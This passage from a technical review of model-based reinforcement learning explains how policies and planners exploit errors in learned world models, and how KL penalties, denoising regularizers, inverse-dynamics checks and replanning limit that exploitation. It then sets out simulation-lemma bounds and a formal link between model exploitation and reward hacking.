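The third term is the main restraint. $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the imitating policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. Suppose that in some situation the imitating policy takes an action once in a thousand times. A new policy that takes it half the time has a divergence of about 2.8. If the imitating policy took that action a quarter of the time, the divergence would be only 0.14. So the penalty, which Dreamer 4 multiplies by $\beta = 0.3$, is largest when the new policy favors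 actions that people rarely took in similar situations, and the results of those actions appear least often in the world model's training data.

Other design choices limit the damage that a false prediction can do. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, so the model begins in a situation like those it was trained on. The policy loss uses only whether a return was above or below the estimate, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means that a rollout with a greatly overestimated return affects the policy no more than one with a slightly overestimated return.

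Two further measures keep the world model from predicting success too often. Half of the clips in the second training phase show players who accomplish one of the tasks. The agent learns to imitate players from those clips but trains its world model only on the other half, an unselected sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model trained only on successes could learn to predict that every attempt to make a pickaxe works. The network also blocks information about the current task from reaching the video predictions. Otherwise the model could learn to show an iron pickaxe whenever the task is to make one.

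Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An agent trained by imitation and built on Gemma 3, a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Dreamer 4 did better after the third phase than before it and reached each milestone sooner, so practice inside the learned model improved real play. Because this comparison covers the whole phase, it can't separate the penalty's effect from that of the other measures.

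The world model is also unusually good. A person who tried to carry out 16 building and crafting tasks inside it succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But its memory covers less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into something else. Staying close to human actions only partly protects against such errors, because a policy might benefit from them while doing things that people often do.

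### Robot policies and imagined success

Object handling is hard for a video model to predict, because contact turns small errors into large ones. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Several groups have tried to improve these policies, or smaller ones also trained by imitation, with reinforcement learning inside a video model.

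Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, report a case in which exploiting a model's errors made a real robot worse. They trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations, nearly all successful. A policy trained in this model improved little, then became unstable as it tried to "hack" the model, and its success rate on the real robot fell. The model had few failures in its training data and often could not represent one. If a policy's grip was slightly off, the model tended to show the object in the gripper anyway. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common error in the models trained on human-collected data.

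They fixed this by collecting different data, letting the robot play with the objects by itself, sometimes overnight. An AI model proposed tasks in words based on what was on the table, and a vision-language-action policy attempted them. Odd instructions such as "Flip the block up-side-down" made the policy behave erratically, which produced the slips, collisions and missed grasps that the demonstrations lacked. After 30 hours of play, a policy trained inside the resulting video model improved its success rate on the real robot by up to 65 percent over the policy it started from. The size of the gain is uncertain because each success rate comes from only 20 trials, which gives a rate near one half a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

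Ordinary tests on successful demonstrations would have given little warning that one of the video models was worse at predicting missed grasps. Yin and colleagues compared predicted and real frames with a standard measure of visual difference, on which lower is better. On clips of successful attempts, the model trained on six hours of demonstrations scored 0.084 and the model trained on six hours of robot play scored 0.082. On missed grasps, they scored 0.080 and 0.066 respectively.

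Variety in the training data was not enough by itself either. A third model was trained on recordings of people steering the robot to play freely with the objects. It was the worst of the three at predicting how often various policies would succeed, and its video was often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that this play differed too much from what the policies do.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of error in *WoVR*, with an example in which the model shows a successful grasp while the real one fails. A rollout that begins at the start of a task has to predict the whole approach, so it may have drifted by the time it reaches the grasp. They therefore start some rollouts from recorded frames just before a critical moment, especially one where the current policy has failed. They also update the video model, which they first train on 1,500 recordings of the original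 policy. Once the policy has improved inside the model, they record it another 1,000 times and train the model further on those recordings.

The comparison uses LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, as a stand-in for reality. All the trained policies in the table had the same budget of 2,500 LIBERO recordings and started from a policy with very little training on demonstrations.

| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
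|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a fixed video model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WoVR also uses a larger and more accurate video model than WMPO, so its lead does not come only from its new way of training the policy. Jiang and colleagues report gains on real robots too.

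The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop. This method also feeds the improved policy's rollouts back to the video model, on the grounds that a fixed model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate model that scores hallucinations, and uses the scores during training to reduce the influence of the world model's errors.

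Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), identifies model exploitation as the characteristic failure of training policies inside a learned model. It adds that when a method filters imagined experience, the share that passes the filter is part of the result. A very strict filter could prevent exploitation by leaving the policy with almost nothing to train on. The survey also cautions that checking whether the data support a rollout does not by itself show that the policy performs better in the real world.

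### When exploitation does little harm

A policy can exploit errors in its model and still improve. WMPO treats its video model as an accurate simulator, yet it raised average success by about ten points. Its success rate did not fall on any of LIBERO's four task groups, though training in the model did not help on the long tasks.

In several of Yin and colleagues' runs with the weaker video models, the policy partly settled into actions that earned high reward in the model but made no sense in reality. Surprisingly, many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that a policy trained in a flawed model learns useful and useless things together, and that some of the useless lessons concern situations that never occur in reality. For example, if the model sometimes makes the cube vanish in mid-grasp, the policy may learn a strange response to an empty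 table. The real cube doesn't vanish, so the robot never uses that response.

Yin and colleagues' training method may have helped. It freezes a policy that learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into movements, so training changes only which noise that policy receives. The robot's movements still come from the frozen policy, a restraint somewhat similar to Dreamer 4's penalty. Yin and colleagues also found that random variation in the video model's predictions made policies more robust, consistent with Ha and Schmidhuber's result.

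The harm grew with longer training. Small errors in depth or contact can make real failures score as successes in the model, and a policy that trains there long enough learns to aim for those outcomes. Its score in the model then keeps rising while its real success falls. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping early, based on trials on the real robot, or penalizing distance from the original policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's choice of temperature also needs real trials.

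People might instead correct the model by looking at its rollouts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing a person two imagined rollouts and asking which is more physically realistic. Someone judging realism will reject a rollout in which a simulated maze runner passes through a wall, but someone judging task performance may choose it because the runner reaches its goal early, which would reinforce the error. The method adjusts the world model to make the preferred rollout more likely, and asks mostly about situations where the model is uncertain.

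With 1,600 such comparisons, the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons in place of people, and the experiment measured prediction accuracy, not the return of a policy. Each comparison also carries little information, so a model that learned from scratch needed about a million of them to match the accuracy it could get from a thousand recorded transitions. The approach suits errors that anyone would notice, such as a fireball that goes out when the player steps aside. It would help less with a grasp that looks right in the video but misses by a few millimetres on the robot.

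## Searching for action sequences with a learned model

Some agents search for a new plan at every decision instead of relying on a trained policy. One search may score thousands of action sequences, so it can exploit a model error within a single decision. Researchers can check the result by running the plan in a simulator and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction.

### A valve plan that broke its pressure limit

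Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, ran this comparison on a simulated chemical reactor. Three valves control two inflows and one outflow. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a shutdown limit of 3,000 kilopascals. (The paper's main text gives the limit as 300, but its appendix gives 3,000 and a target pressure of 2,850.)

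The world model was a recurrent network trained on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional controller. Boney and colleagues then optimized a plan of 300 steps, or 30 hours, with 10,000 rounds of Adam, a standard gradient method. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the measurements diverged from the predictions and the pressure exceeded its limit. There was ample room for such errors because a 300-step plan for three valves contains 900 numbers, and the conventional controller had produced only a small share of the possible combinations.

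They found a more extreme failure on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorized joints. They trained three world models for 300 episodes each, using Chua and colleagues' ensemble method, and then varied only the search method. The runner's average return was 10,955 when they searched with the cross-entropy method. When they used Adam instead, planning failed completely because the chosen actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

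Boney and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy method by itself somewhat limits how much the search exploits model errors. One likely reason is that it refits its distribution to a group of high-scoring plans, so an isolated plan with a falsely high score has limited influence. A gradient search can follow the slope to such a plan.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

Their remedy is to make the planner pay for departing from the agent's past experience. Ideally, the planner would maximize

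$$G + \alpha \sum_{k} \log p(x_k)$$

where $G$ is the predicted return and $x_k$ is a short window of consecutive states and actions from the plan. The density $p$ measures how common such windows are in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Estimating $p$ directly is difficult when a window contains many numbers. Boney and colleagues therefore trained a denoising autoencoder, a network $g$ that receives a window with random noise added and tries to recover the original. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the best possible denoiser satisfies

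$$g(x) = x + \sigma_n^2 \, \nabla \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is now the density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x) - x$ therefore points towards more common windows, and it tends to be large for windows far from the data. In their experiments, the planner maximized

$$G - \alpha \sum_{k} \left\| g(x_k) - x_k \right\|^2$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each window is a single force on a cube. The recorded forces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the added noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best denoiser then multiplies its input by 0.8. It changes a force of 1 by 0.2, for a penalty of 0.04, and a force of 5 by 1, for a penalty of 1. A push five times as large as a typical one therefore receives 25 times the penalty.

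On Half-Cheetah, the penalty raised the cross-entropy method's return from 10,955 to 12,967. Gradient search with Adam, which had failed without the penalty, reached 12,796. These averages come from five episodes with each of three models, and their standard deviations are around 3,000, so the gain for the cross-entropy method is uncertain. The improvement for Adam is much clearer. In the reactor, the results of the penalized plan stayed close to the prediction, and production reached the new rate in about ten hours, much faster than with the conventional controller.

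The penalty also discourages the agent from trying anything new. When Boney and colleagues used it throughout training, the agent learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It never reached the return that the ensemble method achieved after 300 episodes.

A penalty network has its own errors, and a planner might exploit those instead. Boney and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a denoising autoencoder is safe from it because, unlike most density models, it learns the gradient of $\log p$ directly.

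That reply applies to a planner that follows the correction $g(x) - x$ towards common windows. Their planner instead minimized the squared size of the correction, because this was simpler and worked equally well in their tests. The two methods can behave differently. Suppose half of the recorded routes pass a post on the left and half on the right. For a route straight into the post, the pulls to the left and right cancel, so even a perfect denoiser makes no correction and the penalty is zero. A planner that follows the correction would leave this route after the slightest deviation to one side, but one that minimizes the size of the correction could settle there.

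### Generating whole plans from the data

A denoiser can also produce the plans. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du et al., 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that uses a diffusion model trained on whole recorded trajectories. Diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators, learn to remove noise of many strengths.

To make a plan, Diffuser fills in every state and action with random numbers, sets the first state to the agent's current one, and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, it also shifts the plan in the direction that a separate network predicts will increase the return. Ideally, this procedure draws a plan $x$ with probability proportional to

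$$p(x)\, e^{G(x)/\alpha}$$

The logarithm of this expression is $\log p(x) + G(x)/\alpha$, which is the objective Boney and colleagues started from, divided by $\alpha$ and applied to the whole plan at once. If one plan is a million times less likely than another under $p$, its predicted return must be about $13.8\,\alpha$ higher for Diffuser to draw both plans with equal probability.

A planner that samples from this distribution exploits the model's errors less than one that searches for its highest point. But this protection weakens as $\alpha$ shrinks, because the predicted return then counts for more, and the network that predicts it can also be wrong. Diffuser also generates states and actions together, so nothing guarantees that the actions in a plan would lead to its states.

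### Longer searches that lose solved problems

A planner normally runs for a fixed number of iterations, and the agent then executes the final plan. This shows whether the final plan works, but not whether the search found a working plan earlier and then discarded it. To check for this, Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration of a search, each time from the same starting state in a simulator.

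The main example is Wall, a task where the agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The world model is DINO-WM, which predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block. In each of 30 iterations, the cross-entropy planner scores 300 plans and keeps the best 30. It looks for the plan whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.

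Tian and colleagues found that the plan solved 56 percent of the 148 problems after 11 search iterations, 39 percent after 30, and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, measured on the frame the simulator reached, rose after iteration 11. Success rates fell less with LeWorldModel, from a peak of 68 percent to 64 percent on a cube-moving task and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

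Tian and colleagues measure these losses with a planner's adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails among those the plan solved after at least one iteration. On Wall, the search solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52 percent. The best single stopping point, iteration 11, solved only about 83. A fixed earlier limit would recover only part of the loss because the best time to stop differs between problems.

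The adversarial rate can overstate the harm somewhat, because a problem counts as solved if just one of 30 plans succeeds. A plan that ends close to the success threshold might pass after one iteration and narrowly fail after the next. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, but near misses probably don't explain a rate of 52 percent together with a rising true cost.

Tian and colleagues measured the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, using three released world models and two planners, the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI also refines a distribution over action sequences in rounds, but it gives better-scoring candidates more weight when it computes the new average. Seven combinations had rates between 14 and 68 percent, and included both planners and all three models. The other six lost at most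 8 percent of the problems they had solved. DINO-WM had rates of 52 and 68 percent on Wall but 0 percent on two other tasks, so the world model's design alone does not determine the risk.

Other plans fail because the latent distance is a poor guide to the goal. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for object handling, where success depends on an object's position and orientation. Their method, SCALE, reshapes the latent space and improved planning success over LeWorldModel. A poor distance measure can't explain the decline on Wall, though, because Tian and colleagues computed the predicted and true costs with the same measure, and only the predicted cost kept falling.

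### Why simple filters miss the bad plans

Some of the failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the recorded range raised the final plan's success there from 39 to 52 percent and lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent. On the cube task, where only 3 percent of the actions were out of range, clipping left the adversarial rate at 16 percent and slightly reduced success, because the model mispredicted sequences made up of ordinary actions.

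A filter could instead flag plans whose predicted states seem unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues tested several scores of unfamiliarity on problems that the search had solved at least once. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
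| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores depend only on the predicted states, which look familiar even in most failing plans. The last two use the planned actions, which helps a little on Wall and hardly at all on the cube task. A useful check has to compare the actions with the predicted states.

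### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The round-trip check that Tian and colleagues propose makes this comparison with a small inverse-dynamics network, which estimates the actions that lead from one state to another. It works as follows:

1. The network trains on recorded data. It receives two consecutive latent states and learns to estimate the sum of the five actions between them.
2. During planning, the world model predicts the latent states for each candidate plan as usual.
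3. The network estimates an action sum from each pair of consecutive predicted states.
4. The planner compares these estimates with the sums of the planned actions and adds a penalty for any mismatch.

If $\phi$ is the network, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $H$ the number of blocks, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\| \phi(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

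In each iteration, the planner sets $\lambda$ to $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the predicted costs divided by that of the mismatches. This keeps the strength of the penalty stable when the scale of either quantity changes and leaves $\beta$ as the only setting to choose.

Suppose a one-block plan for the cube contains pushes that sum to 8, but the predicted frames show the cube moving only as far as it did in the recordings when the pushes summed to 3. The mismatch is $(8-3)^2 = 25$. A second plan would work and has a mismatch of 1. If the predicted costs are 0.2 for the faulty plan and 0.5 for the working one, the planner would choose the faulty plan without the check. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the costs become 0.70 and 0.52, so the planner chooses the working plan. The check only has to add more to the bad plan's cost than the model's error took away, so it doesn't have to identify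 a bad plan in isolation.

The network estimates a sum because two states often contain no information about the separate actions between them. Five pushes of 1 may move an agent as far as one push of 5 followed by four of 0. On TwoRoom, a network given only the two states explained 96 percent of the variance in the sums, while one that estimated the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. A check that compares separate actions will penalize good plans for details that no network could recover. Tian and colleagues tested such a check, based on an earlier method called ACID, and it raised success on Wall from 39 to 64 percent. Their own round-trip check raised it to 76 percent, and a penalty on disagreement within an ensemble reached 61 percent.

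The table gives results for a single search without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average of the planner's final distribution, while the success rates are for a plan drawn from that distribution.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
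| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
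| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the improvement was statistically significant for five of them. It added only 3.1 percent to planning time on the cube task and 0.2 percent on Wall. But success fell in five of the six combinations with low rates, by 15 percentage points in one case, and Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to those planners.

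Anyone using the check therefore has to measure the adversarial rate first. This means taking about 50 problems and, for each one, running the plan after every iteration from the same starting state. A simulator can reset itself for each trial. With a real robot, 50 problems and 30 iterations would mean 1,500 trials, and someone would have to put the cube back each time.

The check can also miss a false prediction that is consistent with its actions. In the video models that Yin and colleagues studied, an object often appeared in the gripper after a missed grasp. The predicted arm still moves as the actions command, so an inverse-dynamics network could recover the right sums and find no mismatch. The target also suits some tasks better than others. On Reacher, the actions are torques on an arm's joints, whose effects don't simply add up within a block, and success rose only from 37 to 41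 percent.

Boney and colleagues' worry that the search could exploit the penalty applies here too, since the search now optimizes against the inverse-dynamics network as well as the world model. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations with the check in place, success fell from 76 to 65 percent on Wall but rose from 79 to 82 percent on the cube task. The longer search may have found errors on Wall that the check misses, though the experiment does not establish the cause of the decline.

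### The fault behind the worst results

The plans that failed on Wall exploited an error caused by faulty position labels. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded frames but only one in the stored positions, and DINO-WM learned both rates.

After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model a little further, the cross-entropy planner's success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. On a set of 50 problems, the same procedure reached 84 percent success with corrected labels and 42 percent with the original ones, so the extra training alone did not produce the gain.

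The sharpest decline in the study therefore comes from a fixable data error. Clean data might not remove the problem everywhere, because Tian and colleagues did not trace the failures on Reacher or the cube task to any such error. A lower validation loss does not reliably indicate improvement either. On TwoRoom, they recomputed some statistics that the released network uses to rescale its internal values. This cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 percent.

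Training can also target the comparisons a planner makes. A standard world model learns only what followed each recorded action, but a planner has to rank that action against alternatives. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) adds comparisons between recorded and counterfactual actions to the usual prediction objective. It reports better planning with LeWorldModel and another latent model, SMWM, and lower planning error when the agent executes its actions.

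### Searches that find little to exploit

Boney and colleagues had no trouble with Cartpole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent controls a single force, and a few episodes of data were enough to learn an accurate model. The search stayed within the data even without a penalty for leaving it, so adding one made no noticeable difference.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared planning in a learned model with planning in the simulator itself in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*. On four of five tasks, planning in the learned model earned only slightly less reward. They trained the models on data from five stages of another agent's training, which included both random and near-optimal behaviour. Because some of the data already contain successful behaviour, a planner using such a model has less to gain from actions unlike those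 in the data.

Exploitation still occurred on one of those four tasks, in which the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner sometimes tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. When Lutter and colleagues fed ordinary action sequences to the model, it predicted the collision between ball and cup, but the search found sequences for which the predicted ball passed through. On the fifth task, with a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that made the predicted body float in mid-air. However, the humanoid model's predictions also went badly wrong without a search.

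Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for model exploitation by a gradient-based planner on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright with one motor. The gaps between predicted and actual returns were small, so they conclude that the agent may not be exploiting its model. They suggest this is because the agent plans only 15 steps ahead and replans after every step.

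The search also uses little computation. The planner takes five action sequences from a learned policy and improves each with one gradient step, which requires 75 predictions from the world model per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet's cross-entropy search. A planner that makes so few changes to a policy's suggestions has little opportunity to find an error in the model, so the result on Acrobot is weak evidence about longer searches or bodies with many joints. Spieler and Behnke found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon reduced performance on some tasks, possibly because of errors in the model.

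Their other experiments suggest that a gradient search depends heavily on where it starts. They tested the planner with two existing agents that normally use MPPI. With BMPC, which has a strong learned policy, the gradient planner's average score over 24 tasks was 20.5 percent higher than MPPI's. With TD-MPC2, whose policy is much weaker, MPPI did better, scoring 657 to the gradient planner's 433 on one group of eight tasks. When they started the gradient search from random actions, the score on a humanoid running task dropped from 531 to 7, even though they gave the planner about a hundred times as many starting points and five gradient steps instead of one.

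Changing how the world model is trained can also help gradient search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* synthesizes extra training data for the model and reports that gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on object-handling and navigation tasks in a tenth of the time. The failure on Half-Cheetah came from a long optimization with nothing to keep the plan near the data, and these results show that it is not typical of gradient search in general.

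### What replanning repairs

An agent that replans can recover from a bad plan if it can still succeed from the state it ends up in. Tian and colleagues measured how much replanning helps by also running the planners under each benchmark's usual replanning procedure.

| Cross-entropy planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| One plan, with check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
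| With replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| With replanning and check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The gain on Wall is large for two reasons. The usual procedure there stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, so the first plan already solves 54 percent of the problems. The second plan raises the total to 88 percent, because an agent that ends up on the wrong side of the wall can still walk back to the door.

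Replanning helped much less on the cube task, where success rose only from 64 to 70 percent. The check gave a larger gain with a single plan, and combining it with replanning raised success to 81 percent. A dropped cube may be harder to recover from than a wrong turn, and replanning doesn't correct the model's errors. For the reactor, replanning after a plan has broken the pressure limit would be too late to prevent the damage.

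Frequent replanning can make exploitation worse. Many planners save time by starting each search from the previous solution, shifted forward by one step. Boney and colleagues point out that the optimization then continues from one decision to the next, so each action receives many more iterations than the limit set for each decision. If a search goes wrong after 11 iterations, a limit of 10 per decision therefore offers little protection. Spieler and Behnke's planner also reuses old solutions, but it weights them at only 10 percent and the policy's new suggestion at 90 percent.

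An agent that executes one action and then replans needs only the first action of each plan to be right. But it chooses that action by the return predicted for the whole plan, including the last steps, where the model's errors have had the most time to build up.

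## How model accuracy limits how far ahead an agent can safely plan

Small errors in single-step predictions can add up to a large error in a plan's predicted return. The simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), gives an upper bound on that error. The bound shows how far ahead an agent can use a model of a given accuracy to plan before the predicted return might be seriously wrong.

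### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares a policy's expected return in the real environment with its expected return in the world model. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's reward function is correct, so only its transition probabilities can be wrong. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if a gripped cube slips with probability 0.03 and the model predicts 0.02, the distance is 0.01.

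Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return when no reward exceeds 1. In its usual form, the lemma states that for every policy $\pi$, the true return $J(\pi)$ and the predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$ satisfy

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \delta\, h(h-1)$$

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer plan gives the model more chances to make an error, and each error can affect more reward.

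For long horizons this limit can be useless. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $h = 100$, it allows an error of 495, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the way the usual proof adds up errors. Imagine a real and a predicted rollout that start in the same state. At each step, they can stay together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so after $t$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Rollouts that have already separated can't separate again, but the usual proof adds a fresh $\delta$ at every step anyway. In the worst case, the policy earns 1 per step in one environment and nothing in the other once the rollouts have separated. The difference in return is then

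$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[1 - (1-\delta)^t\right] \;=\; \frac{\delta\, h(h-1)}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}$$

In the example, this gives 83 instead of 495.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit would hold in every case, using an example with two states. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds a cube. According to the model, the cube never slips. In reality, it slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and the robot can't pick it up again. With $h = 100$, this small error makes the predicted return 100, when the true return is about 50.

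The lemma covers every policy, including the one a planner picks for its high predicted return. At worst, the model underestimates the best policy's return by the full limit and overestimates the chosen policy's return by the same amount, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by at most twice the limit.

$\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those missing from the training data. An agent can measure its average error on recorded transitions, but a single badly wrong prediction elsewhere could bring $\delta$ close to 1. For continuous positions, total variation distance also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the real position. If the real cube always stops at one exact point and the model always predicts a point a millimetre away, the distance is 1, the same as for a prediction on the other side of the room. Lobel and Parr mention related work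 that measures errors differently for dynamics that vary smoothly.

### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A planner can choose well with inaccurate predictions if the model ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines model exploitation by ranking. A real environment and a world model are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

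$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

Because this definition doesn't involve a search, it includes cases where a planner could go wrong but doesn't. A planner can also overestimate its return without any such reversal, as in the earlier example of a hundred equally good plans.

The paper's main theorem is that reversals are almost unavoidable in problems with finitely many states and actions. Any set of policies that contains an open set includes a reversed pair, except in the trivial case where all policies have the same return in the model or in reality, or when the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in those probabilities.

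To see why, suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities: $p$, the chance that the arm pushes hard, and $q$, the chance that it adjusts its grip when the cube tilts. In the model, raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the return, and raising $q$ by 0.01 adds 0.01. In reality, the gains are 0.01 for $p$ and 0.03 for $q$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 and lowering $q$ by 0.01 therefore increases the predicted return by 0.02 but reduces the true return by 0.02, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

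The gradients of the predicted and true returns determine how much each return gains from a small change to the policy. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of policies is free of such reversals only if the gradients point the same way at every policy in it. The harder part of the proof shows that the model must then rank all policies correctly. In a finite problem, each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere.

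The theorem also holds if the planner considers only policies within some margin of the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies. Ruling out bad or very random policies therefore doesn't remove every reversal.

### How model exploitation relates to reward hacking

The definition adapts one for errors in the reward function from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes an imperfect proxy reward function and does badly by the true one. Under their definition, two reward functions for the same environment are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

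Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for reward functions, but their proof relies on the return being linear in the rewards. If every reward doubles, so does the return. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing a probability at one step affects which states the policy reaches at every later step. The newer proof compares gradients, so it covers both rewards and transition probabilities.

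Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose the real robot has a careful policy and a hasty one, and the world model wrongly prefers the hasty one. Keep the real environment and count how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted:

| | Cube in gripper | Cube on floor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 8 | 2 |
| Hasty policy | 3 | 7 |
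| Difference (hasty minus careful) | −5 | +5 |

The differences can also serve as a new reward function, which pays −5 for each step with the cube in the gripper and +5 for each step with it on the floor. The careful policy then scores −30 and the hasty one 20. The new reward function therefore ranks the hasty policy first in the real environment, as the world model did with the original rewards. This construction works for any pair of policies whose ranking the world model reverses, because the hasty policy's lead equals the sum of the squared differences, here 50. But a designer would be unlikely to write the rewards it produces, so it establishes a mathematical link but not a common cause.

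Some reward hacking cannot be reproduced by an error in a world model. Suppose a designer wants a robot to press the left button but accidentally rewards it for pressing the right one. This is reward hacking because the two reward functions rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. No error in a world model could cause the same mistake, because the reward depends only on which button the robot presses, not on what happens next.

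The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any such list, some proxy reward ignores certain differences between policies without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a task with two states and three policies to show that world models have no such guarantee. However, the example isn't dangerous, because every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in only one, and the third earns nothing.

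### Calculating a safe horizon

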